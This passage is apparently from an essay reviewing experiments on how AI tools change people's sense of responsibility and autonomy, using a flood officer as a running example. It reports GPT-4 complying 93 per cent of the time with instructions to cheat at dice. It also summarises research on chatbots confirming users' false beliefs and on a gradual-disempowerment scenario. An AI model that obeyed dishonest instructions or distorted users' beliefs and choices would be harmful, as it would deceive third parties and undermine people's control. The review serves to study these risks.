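Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. The drone flew itself until it met trouble, such as bad weather. The supervisor then had seven seconds to choose one of up to six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some people with all six actions and others with four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, a safe action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone had experienced at least one crash before answering questions about responsibility.

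People with only one action left felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions. It is less clear whether the restriction changed how responsible people thought the AI was. The paper's abstract reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

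In the tenth round, people with six available actions could no more prevent the crash than people with one, but they had no way of knowing this. How responsible people felt therefore seems to have depended on how much choice they thought they had. Another explanation is that people with several actions had chosen wrongly more often in the earlier rounds, and may have felt responsible partly because they remembered those mistakes.

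People offered only one action could reject it, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of their decisions, and rejecting it would not have saved the drone. A flood officer given a single finished evacuation plan is in a similar position. She can refuse to sign it, but then she has no plan. If the tool offered her two workable plans, she might feel more responsible for the one she picked. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could abuse this by adding options that nobody would sensibly choose, which would preserve people's feeling of responsibility without giving them any more control.

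### Working beside a program that can also act

People may feel less in control when a program could act in their place, even if they are still free to act themselves. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) describes two online experiments in which people were asked to stop a growing circle before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a program with a smiling face that could also stop the circle. Bobby stepped in only once the circle was large, so a person who waited might not have to do anything.

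After each round, people rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The analysis included only rounds in which they had stopped the circle themselves. In the first experiment, 123 participants gave an average rating of 69 when alone and 63 when Bobby could act. In the second, with 102 participants, the averages were 72 and 62. When Bobby was on screen but could only watch, the average was 70, statistically indistinguishable from working alone. People therefore felt less control because Bobby could step in, and Bobby's presence alone made little difference.

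A less direct measure gave the opposite result. People tend to perceive less time between an action and its effect when they caused the effect deliberately, so some psychologists use this shortening as a sign of an unconscious sense of control. Le and colleagues found slightly more shortening when Bobby could act. But psychologists disagree about whether the shortening reflects intention or only a belief that one event caused another. In the second experiment, the shortening also did not differ significantly between rounds when Bobby could act and rounds when it only watched. The conscious ratings are stronger evidence and are closer to felt responsibility as defined here.

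*The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) compares the result to people in a crowd who each assume that someone else will help. Dolan notes that the experiments had no human partner for comparison, so they can't show whether software affects people differently than a human partner would. Earlier experiments suggest it may not. In *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from the same university, people reported less control regardless of whether they believed their partner was a human, a robot or an ordinary computer program.

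Control and responsibility are also different. The officer may feel little control over a river but great responsibility for warning people about it. People's reactions to losing points in a game are poor evidence of how someone would feel about that duty.

### Handing over a moral decision

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) let participants either choose between two charitable donations or delegate the decision entirely. Depending on their group, participants could delegate to an AI or to another participant. The options were a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child, which was the default, and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both charities help prevent deaths among young children, and the researchers paid out one donation in ten.

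In both experiments, most people kept the decision, but they were more likely to delegate it when the delegate was an AI than when it was a person. In the first, with 800 people, the figures were 17 and 7 per cent. In the second, with much larger samples from Germany and the United States, they were 28 and 18 per cent. This is surprising because earlier research found that people generally dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. People may dislike the idea in general but still welcome a machine when they face a hard choice themselves.

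People who delegated rated their responsibility about three quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale, and the drop was about a quarter of a point larger when they delegated to an AI. But these people chose to delegate, and some may have felt less responsible from the start, so the comparison can't show how much delegating changed how responsible they felt.

People's reasons for delegating complicate the idea that they wanted to escape responsibility. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision. Only 19 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44 per cent of those who delegated to a person, although that group had fewer than 30 people. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people persuaded themselves that the AI was competent because this made delegating easier to justify. In support, they found that people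 rated AI's moral abilities higher when they could delegate a real donation to it than when the donation was hypothetical. The difference was small, 2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale, and the researchers had told people almost nothing about the AI. An officer who knew how well her tool had performed would have less room to persuade herself that it was competent.

### Cheating through a machine

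Some people may use a machine to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with dice in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. People privately saw the results of ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make up to 60 cents by claiming ten sixes. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program report for them. The groups with a program differed in how they instructed it.

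| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were similar whether people had to use the program or could choose to. The researchers assigned the methods at random, so the first experiment is good evidence that the form of delegation affected honesty. Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction, such as turning a dial towards profit, lets them gain from cheating without spelling out a rule like "when I roll a two, report a six".

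This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured honesty, not how responsible people felt. They also can't show that the dial worked because people were instructing a machine. A manager who vaguely tells her staff to "do whatever it takes" may feel the same relief.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, directly compared the plain-language instructions people wrote for machines with those they wrote for humans. About a quarter of the instructions in the dice task asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. There was some evidence of such a difference when the researchers also considered a tax evasion task.

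The larger difference was in compliance. Told to cheat as much as possible on the dice, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and human agents 42 per cent, although the humans would have earned a bonus for complying. In the tax task, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But when an organisation delegates to AI instead of people, it can lose the safeguard of human refusal without noticing. If the officer asked her deputy to exaggerate flood damage to win a bigger grant, he might refuse, and she would have to think about what she had asked.

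### People who take more responsibility beside an AI

Other researchers have found that people hold themselves more responsible when they work with an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a team at a bank, made up of either two people or a person and an AI. The team had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, and the story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members using a slider from 0 to 100.

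In all four studies, participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the human worked with an AI than with a colleague. This was true whether they imagined being the human or judged somebody else. In the last study, people assigned themselves 56 points when their partner was an AI and 45 when it was a colleague. When they judged a third person called Jo, the figures were 64 and 55. People were more lenient towards themselves than towards Jo, but having an AI partner raised both scores by about the same amount. The severity of the mistake made no significant difference.

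Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less free to decide, so they expect its human partner to question it and take ownership of the result. In one study, differences in perceived freedom statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated freedom and responsibility on similar sliders, one after the other, so their first answer may have influenced the next. They were also imagining the job and the mistake, so they had nothing to lose by accepting blame. The researchers had not registered their analyses in advance, although the effect appeared in every study.

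The slider also limits what the result means, because it records how people divide responsibility between two parties, not how much they feel in total. In the first study, people working with an AI gave themselves 48 out of 100 points and the AI the rest. They couldn't assign any to the bank's managers or to the company that built the AI.

Experiments with managers support the same conclusion. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability* describes research by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński on ethically questionable marketing decisions. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendation felt more responsible than managers who relied on a human team that used AI tools, and they became less willing to go ahead. Other people also blamed them more when the results were bad. The university suggests that someone who approves an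 algorithm's proposal knows that only she can answer for it.

Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?* reports a related study in which more than 400 managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. They took more responsibility when an algorithm had recommended using it than when the human resources department had. The managers could tell themselves that human resources staff were experts who must have had good reasons. The difference disappeared when the decision broke no ethical norm. If that holds more widely, the officer might feel no special responsibility for a routine bus timetable but feel it strongly when the tool proposes leaving a nursing home until last.

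The university calls this a "bright side" of AI, and it may be one if managers who feel more responsible act more carefully. It also asks whether the feeling will last once AI becomes familiar. An officer may feel very responsible when she signs her first AI-drafted plan, but much less so after she has signed two hundred.

### Why the results differ

These studies gave people different roles and compared AI with different things.

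| Study | What the person did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | Took the only action the AI allowed | Choosing from several actions | Felt less responsible |
| Le and colleagues | Acted beside a program that could also act | Acting alone | Felt less in control |
| Hüholt and Szech | Gave the whole decision to an AI | Giving it to another person | Reported less responsibility |
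| Nyilasy and colleagues | Imagined making a mistake in a team with an AI | The same mistake with a colleague | Took a larger share of responsibility |
| Poznań University of Economics and Business | Followed an AI's advice | Following a human team's advice | Felt more responsible |

Some of these results are easy to reconcile. Suppose the officer would rate her responsibility for a bad evacuation at 9 out of 10 if she had planned it alone, 7 if she had used the planning tool, and 5 if she had planned it with an experienced colleague. She would feel less responsible with the tool than alone, but more responsible than with the colleague, so an experiment's result would depend on which comparison it made. However, the thesis on human and robotic partners suggests that people may not always feel more responsible when working with a tool than with a person.

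How responsible people consider an AI's user also depends on what the AI is compared with. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes research by Louis Longin and colleagues in which people divided responsibility between a driver and an AI assistant, but not between a driver and an ordinary instrument. Someone using an AI may therefore be held less responsible than someone using a simple tool, but more responsible than someone working with a human colleague.

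The conflict between the donation experiments and the studies of managers is harder to explain in this way, because both compared AI with people. The most likely explanation is that the managers received advice and still had to decide, whereas people who delegated their donation gave up the decision and never learned the result. People may feel more responsible after accepting advice from an algorithm than from a colleague, because they can't tell themselves that the adviser shares the responsibility. Delegating, by contrast, lets them avoid deciding. The drone experiment suggests that approving the only available option feels more like delegating, even though the person still presses the button.

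No single experiment has varied whether people decide alone, receive advice or delegate, whether the other party is an AI or a person, and whether participants judge themselves or somebody else, while keeping the decision the same. Some studies also find no effect. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2019 experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel in which people felt about equally responsible in all-human teams and in teams with a computer. Fogle (2026), in *Examining Moral Susceptibility in AI vs. Human-Assisted Decision-Making*, concludes that the presence of AI alone did not meaningfully change people's moral judgements.

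In the flood office, an officer's sense of responsibility probably depends more on how she works with the AI than on whether she uses it. An officer who sets priorities, compares two plans and rejects one has good reason to feel responsible for the result. If she sets a dial to "lowest cost" and approves whatever plan comes back, she can more easily avoid thinking about who will be evacuated last.

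### Who gets the blame

The injured bus passengers will judge the officer too, and they may not care how responsible she felt. The bank and marketing studies suggest they would blame her more for following an AI than for following a person. But people may be more lenient when someone delegates the whole task. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if she had delegated the task to a machine rather than a human. They also cite work by Dong and Bocian, who found that people assigned more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. The officer and the passengers could therefore disagree about how much of the fault was the software's.

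These experiments give observers a short story with two or three possible culprits. Real harms usually involve many more, and it can take an investigation to find them. Without an investigation, people may blame the operator closest to the accident, whom Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

### Robodebt and the many people behind a program

Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation but not AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax records showed only annual income. Unless the person supplied better evidence, the scheme assumed they had earned 1/26 of the annual figure every fortnight.

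Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the next six months. The calculation would put her income at A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, even when she earned nothing. She could then receive a demand to repay benefits she had been entitled to, and would have to find old payslips to prove her entitlement. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people in this way, and later agreed to refund or cancel them.

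A Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". It did not treat the harm as a computer error. It traced the decisions that had created the scheme, kept it going and protected it from criticism, and it made separate findings about the people who took them:

- **Creating the scheme.** Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income like this might be unlawful without a change in the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not make this clear. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the need for new legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding.
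- **Keeping it going.** The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, did nothing of substance when she encountered information that exposed its illegality.
- **Protecting it from criticism.** Alan Tudge, a later minister, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage people from complaining, which the commission considered an abuse of power. It also found that officials had misled the ombudsman who was investigating the scheme.

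In a sealed chapter, the commission recommended referring some individuals for possible civil action or criminal prosecution. This was a problem of many hands but not a responsibility gap, because several people had known enough to ask whether the scheme was lawful and had enough authority to stop it. They had contributed in different ways, so the commission could criticise each of them for something specific without deciding how much of the harm each had caused.

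The people who felt responsible also lacked the power to act. Colleen Taylor, an employee who checked debts, warned senior officials that the scheme was producing wrong ones, but she could not stop it. Benefit recipients bore the effects of the errors for years, in repayments, lost time and distress, before the officials who made the decisions had to explain them in public.

Robodebt's error, dividing a year's income by 26, was easy to understand. If a machine-learning model had picked out the debts, investigators might have struggled to explain why it chose a particular person. Even without understanding how the model worked, they could still have asked which officials approved it, what legal advice those officials had received, and why they continued after the complaints began.

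### The school in Minab

The same questions apply to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, where the harm was far graver. An armed force may use AI in a campaign without AI having selected a particular building, and a person may approve a target without having had a real chance to reject it. Investigators would need to trace the decision from the first record of the building to the order to fire, including who listed it as a target, when anyone last checked what it was used for, whether software ranked it or only displayed it, and how long the people who approved it had to review it.

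Who is at fault depends on the answer. If a record was wrong before any software used it, the people who maintained the record would have to explain why. If the record was right and a program misread it, scrutiny would shift to the people who tested the program and judged it fit for choosing targets. If reviewers had only moments for each target, the commanders who set that pace would bear much of the responsibility, whether a program or human analysts produced the list.

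## Do shared tools narrow what people and groups choose?

An officer who can plan an evacuation by hand, and who feels fully responsible for it, may still lose some autonomy if she is choosing among plans that her software picked. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who values a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it, she has acted against her own values, although she could have written a good comment herself.

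### Options and criteria

The simplest way for a tool to narrow a choice is to leave out options. Suppose the officer's planning tool offers three plans for the riverside district, and all three move everyone out by bus because the developers built the tool to schedule vehicles. Moving the residents of a solid six-storey block to its upper floors might be safer, but no plan includes it. She is free to think of it herself, and with enough time she might. Under time pressure she may consider only the plans the tool offers, much as the drone supervisors with a single option hardly ever rejected it.

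Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI affects what people attend to before they consciously deliberate, and that conventional oversight can't reach this effect. They offer no data of their own. The claim seems too strong for the flood office, where the officer can ask the vendor what the tool leaves out, though she will ask only if she suspects that something is missing.

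A tool can also set the criteria for comparing options. Suppose it scores each plan out of 100 by how many people it evacuates per hour. The nursing home holds only 60 people and takes an hour to empty, so the highest-scoring plans evacuate it late. The officer might strongly disagree with that if asked. But she sees one plan with 91 points and another with 84, and choosing the 84 feels like choosing a worse plan.

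### When every county has the same forecast

So far the problem concerns one officer. Others arise when many people rely on the same tool.

Averaging several forecasts usually improves accuracy because some are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. They cancel less if the forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters predict the height of the river, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of s feet and no tendency to be too high or too low. The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The typical error of the average is then:

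s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

The table gives the results when each forecaster's typical error is 2 feet.

| Correlation between errors | Average of 10 forecasts | Average of 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 feet | 0.20 feet |
| 0.5 | 1.48 feet | 1.42 feet |
| 0.8 | 1.81 feet | 1.79 feet |
| 1 | 2.00 feet | 2.00 feet |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent ones, which would be off by 1.41 feet. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because averaging removes only the error they don't share. If a hundred officers consult the same model, an emergency manager who sees them agree may be far too confident.

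A shared tool can also reduce every county's risk while increasing the region's. Suppose ten counties lend one another buses, and the arrangement works unless four or more run short at once. If each county has its own forecast and a 10 per cent chance of running short, independently of the others, the arrangement fails in about 1.3 per cent of storms. If they all adopt a better tool that halves each county's risk to 5 per cent but makes the same errors everywhere, they all run short together, and the arrangement fails in 5 per cent of storms. Real errors would fall somewhere between fully independent and identical.

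It is less certain how alike people's judgements become in practice. Schoenegger and colleagues' trial found no consistent evidence that chatbots harm a crowd's combined forecast. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one on creative ideas and one on writing, that found AI assistance can make people's output more alike. Shin and colleagues found that Go players made more new moves after superhuman programs appeared. This does not show that players became less alike, because a move counted as new if nobody had played it before, so they could have become more inventive than their predecessors and also more like one another.

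### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a traffic forecast can make it wrong because drivers, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. Suppose 1,200 cars are set to leave town in the next hour, 900 by the river road and 300 by the hill road, and each road can carry 600. An officer's tool correctly predicts a jam on the river road, and she publishes the forecast. Half of the river-road drivers switch to the hill road. The river road now has 450 cars and flows freely, while the hill road has 750 and jams.

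For its forecast to stay accurate after publication, the tool would have to predict how many drivers will react to it. It might find that a milder warning would make only 300 drivers switch, which would put 600 cars on each road. That would be a good result, but the officer would be choosing a forecast for its effect on drivers instead of telling them what she expects. Drivers who believed they were making up their own minds would be following her traffic plan. She could avoid this by publishing the plan and asking every third river-road driver to take the hill road.

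Some forecasts cause what they predict. If the tool predicts that the school shelter will be full by eight, families may rush there and fill it by seven. The officer would then see that the prediction was right and might trust the next one more.

### Recruiters who inherited their criteria

Hiring offers evidence about the second route, in which a tool sets the criteria. In late 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who had used generative AI in hiring (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Most felt that they made the decisions themselves and left only minor tasks to the software, such as writing the job description, drafting the interview questions, producing the rubric for scoring answers and summarising what each candidate said.

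One recruitment director insisted that his organisation used no AI for "real decisions". He also described how Google's Gemini transcribed a conversation with the hiring manager and turned it into the themes, questions and scoring rubric for the job, after which "we don't have to do too much". Once, his team used a rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item didn't belong, and the team found they were scoring candidates on something nobody had asked them about. The director said the mistake led to inappropriate rankings.

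Surati and colleagues call the software an "invisible architect" because it sets the framework within which people decide. Another recruiter's account supports this. She said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15 per cent of candidates that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because the agent only did what she told it to. Her view of her authority is reasonable, but she would be unlikely to discover a good candidate among the other 85 per cent.

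The evidence that people overlooked a changed criterion comes from one director's memory of his team's mistake. The researchers didn't observe any hiring. They also had no comparison group of recruiters without AI, who inherit old job descriptions and rubrics from colleagues too. Some interviewees were well aware of the software's influence, and one said that people "lean on it" for information when they decide. The study convincingly describes how a person with the final say can fail to notice criteria, but it can't show how often this happens.

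It also includes a case in which ChatGPT widened the choice. A chief executive was unwilling to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the woman. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, she did well in a take-home assessment, and the executive hired her.

The applicants were using AI as well. Each had a good reason to polish a résumé, but because many had similar help, résumés became less useful for telling them apart. Recruiters used to look for a perfect match with the job description, but they reported receiving applications that matched so closely that they no longer trusted them. Several fell back on "gut instinct" and on whether a candidate would fit the company's culture, which Surati and colleagues warn may bring back the biases that recruiters hoped AI would remove.

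### What people ask a chatbot to decide

Sharma and colleagues looked for losses of autonomy in ordinary conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead researchers worked. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation can carry a risk of each:

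- Reality distortion, for instance when the AI confirms a user's belief that her colleagues are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion, when a user leaves it to the AI to say what is right or wrong, or whether her partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, when a user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to an estranged brother.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical help, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic published these approximate rates.

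| Risk in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe in at least one category, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. In most of the worrying conversations, users sought the AI's judgement willingly. They asked what to say or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer.

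These rates measure how often conversations were risky, not how often they caused harm. Well under one conversation in a thousand showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against her values. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since people who regret sending a message may never return to say so. The rates of severe cases are also less certain than they look. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe reality distortion, half of the conversations with that rating would be mistakes.

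How users rated the conversations may matter more for tools like the flood officer's. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or down, those in all three categories with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when the user seemed to have acted on the AI's moral judgement or sent its words and regretted it. But users who had apparently come to believe something false still rated the conversation highly.

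People who leave ratings aren't typical users, and some of them may have valued being told what to do. A developer who improves a tool by giving users more of what they rate highly could still end up with one that makes their decisions for them. A test of a model that Anthropic uses to predict people's preferences was somewhat reassuring, because selecting the answers it scored highest didn't substantially increase the share of disempowering ones, though it didn't reduce that share either. The risk of disempowerment in rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI, its users or the people leaving ratings had changed.

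When a flood officer asks a chatbot about bus routes, her question has little in common with that of someone asking whether to leave her husband. The questions are more alike when the officer asks whether it would be wrong to evacuate the nursing home last, because both depend on values. If she accepts the answer without question, she is letting the chatbot set the criteria for her decision.

### When software negotiates for the towns

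Groups can lose autonomy in the same ways as individuals, and also in ways that arise only when people have to deal with one another. In Forethought's design, each of the three towns would have a software delegate that reads the town's documents, questions its representatives about their priorities, and bargains with the other delegates through a neutral mediator. The delegate would ask the town about any important question on which it couldn't confidently predict the town's view. It would return with a proposed deal and an explanation of why getting more would be difficult.

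The first risk is to the mandate, the authority a town gives its negotiator to make some concessions and not others. When a human negotiator has to ask the council whether the school gym is available, the councillors argue about it, hear from the head teacher and may change their minds. An AI delegate that predicts a yes with enough confidence will proceed without consulting the council. Even if it correctly predicts what the council thought last month, the council loses a chance to reconsider. A vague mandate is also risky, because Köbis and colleagues' dice experiments suggest that some towns that wouldn't tell a person to lie about spare beds would tell an AI delegate to "get the best deal".

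Negotiators also get practice in compromise. If a shelter loses power at midnight, the towns have to renegotiate within minutes, perhaps with the phones down. Representatives who worked out the original deal know which concessions were easy and whom to contact, while those who only approved it may have to start over.

Negotiating parties also learn the reasons for each other's positions. The smallest town may seem selfish for offering only 40 beds until its mayor explains that it has one nurse. Forethought wants the mediator to keep such explanations confidential, which would encourage the mayor to be honest but leave her neighbours thinking she is selfish. This secrecy can make a deal possible, but it can also prevent the parties from understanding each other unless the mayor lets the mediator share her reason.

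Forethought's account of AI delegates describes a design but reports no test results, so these losses are plausible but unproven. The Habermas Machine is only a partial test because its participants spoke for themselves. A better test would have some pairs of councils negotiate in person and others through delegates, then disrupt both kinds of deal a month later by closing a shelter. If the councils with delegates repaired their deals just as quickly and could explain the other side's position just as well, there would be much less reason to worry about losing practice at negotiating. Human negotiation can also teach people the wrong things.

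### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity as a whole could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tries to take it.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people to work, think and pay taxes, so they can't neglect human needs for long without failing. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI can do most of that work better and more cheaply, the need for people disappears, and people lose much of their bargaining power. A county that depends on its residents' taxes has a reason to keep them safe and satisfied. That reason would be weaker if most of its revenue came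 from taxing AI companies.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this hard to resist, because firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. People also couldn't easily protect their economic position through politics, since the companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might live well for a time on investments or government payments while having less and less say over the economy's direction. In the worst case, they couldn't afford land, energy or food.

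The paper and the study of Claude conversations share two contributors, which suggests a link between the two scales. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will probably compete with teams that use AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects values that their members don't hold, the economy could drift away from human values while people remained formally in charge. A company whose rivals approve AI-drafted plans in seconds is a better example of this pressure than the flood office, because counties don't compete with each other over flood response.

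The strongest criticism is that the argument doesn't explain why *everyone* would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as rough notes, points out that people own the companies, land and machines. If wages disappear, income will go to them, and they can have AI invest it. They will also remain the customers whose tastes shape culture. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. All this assumes that AI systems do what their owners want. If they don't, the author thinks the main danger is AI that seeks power, which is an older worry. The author guesses that a world in which AI is well aligned but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

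This is a strong objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it gives the officer and the three towns little reason to feel reassured. They don't own AI companies, and the critic accepts that most people could lose influence in the way the paper describes. The two sides disagree more about who would stay in control than about whether ordinary citizens would.

The critic also denies that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since people are often selfish or incompetent, and AI that shared their aims might give them more control over what happens to them. The critic adds that problems that develop slowly leave time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may notice the problem and still fail to act, because they will have less power. The argument on both sides is almost entirely theoretical and depends on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we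 need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in all scenarios of this kind.

### People who had no adviser

Whether a tool narrows people's choices depends on the choices they had before. Suppose the largest of the three towns employs a planner and a lawyer, while the smallest has only a part-time mayor. The large town drafted the shelter agreement, and the mayor signed it because she lacked the time and knowledge to suggest anything else. An AI delegate that explained the draft, found the clause about who pays for damage and proposed two alternatives would give her options that her neighbours always had. She might lose some of the little negotiating practice she had.

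The interviews with recruiters provide a little evidence of this. One recruiter used AI to explain unfamiliar technical jobs in plain language, and said it helped her talk to candidates who would otherwise have hung up on her. She also thought she would have learned much more from proper training. That is a fair criticism if her employer would have paid for the training, but many people who turn to a chatbot don't have that option.

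A shared tool can reduce variety across a group even when it helps each person in it. Fifty small-town mayors working alone might each think of one evacuation plan and together produce twenty different ones. If they all use the same tool, each may have three good plans to choose from, but the same three in every town. Most of the mayors would be better off, but the region would have fewer plans in use. If all three relied on the same bridge, no town nearby would have tried a plan that avoids it.

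## Which designs keep the benefit without the loss?

A part-time mayor benefits from a tool that gives her three good evacuation plans. She would benefit more if using it for a year also taught her something about evacuations, and if she still regarded the plan she signed as her own decision. That depends partly on the tool's design. One tool can write a finished plan, while another running on the same model prompts the mayor to say what she would do first.

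### What a design has to achieve

A design keeps the benefit without the loss only if people continue to perform well with the tool, perform no worse without it, and feel no less responsible for the results. To check this, researchers have to compare people who use the tool with similar people who don't. They need to measure how well each group performs with its usual resources, how well both later perform with no tool, and how responsible each feels for the results. Tsipursky (2026) notes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that most commercial evaluations measure little beyond performance with the tool.

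Even assisted performance can mislead if researchers report only an average. Tsipursky describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did consulting tasks. Those with AI did better on 18 tasks that suited it, but were less likely than those without it to solve a problem the researchers had chosen because the AI would handle it badly. A county testing a planning tool should therefore include a night when a gauge has failed.

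A small study can easily miss a large loss, so a finding of "no significant loss" also isn't enough. The county should decide beforehand how much loss it would accept, then check whether the results rule out a greater one.

### Two tutors in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on design, which tested AI tutors in mathematics lessons with nearly 1,000 pupils. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on exercises and then took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the exercises. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes, while others also had one of two chatbots built on GPT-4.

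*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani and colleagues, includes the instructions for both the plain chatbot and the guided tutor. The plain chatbot was instructed to tutor the pupil and follow the pupil's instructions carefully, so a pupil who asked for the answer usually got one. The guided tutor had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. It was instructed to ask for the pupil's own work first, start with the smallest useful hint and never reveal the full solution.

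The table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the average score of the classes without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

In practice sessions, pupils who used the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and those who used the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without AI, and the guided tutor group did about as well as them.

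When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answers, it got only 51 per cent right, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the poor exam results. Its logical errors lowered pupils' practice scores, yet there was no sign that pupils then did worse on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, although pupils should have found them easier to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were copying. Pupils with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer, while those with the guided tutor wrote more messages and increasingly offered their own attempts.

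The guided tutor avoided the harm but didn't raise exam scores, although its users believed they had done better. The published standard error implies that their true result was probably between 9 per cent below and 7 per cent above that of pupils without AI. This rules out a loss as large as the estimate for the plain chatbot, but not a small one.

A school may find that disappointing, since practice scores have little value in themselves. In a flood office, however, residents depend on how well the officer does with her tool, so doubling her assisted performance without changing her unaided skill would be a great success, provided she still felt responsible for the plan. The experiment didn't measure whether pupils felt the work was theirs.

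The guided tutor would be hard to copy during a flood because nobody can give the software the correct plan in advance. It would suit exercises based on past floods, where the county knows which roads flooded and when.

### Later experiments with tutors

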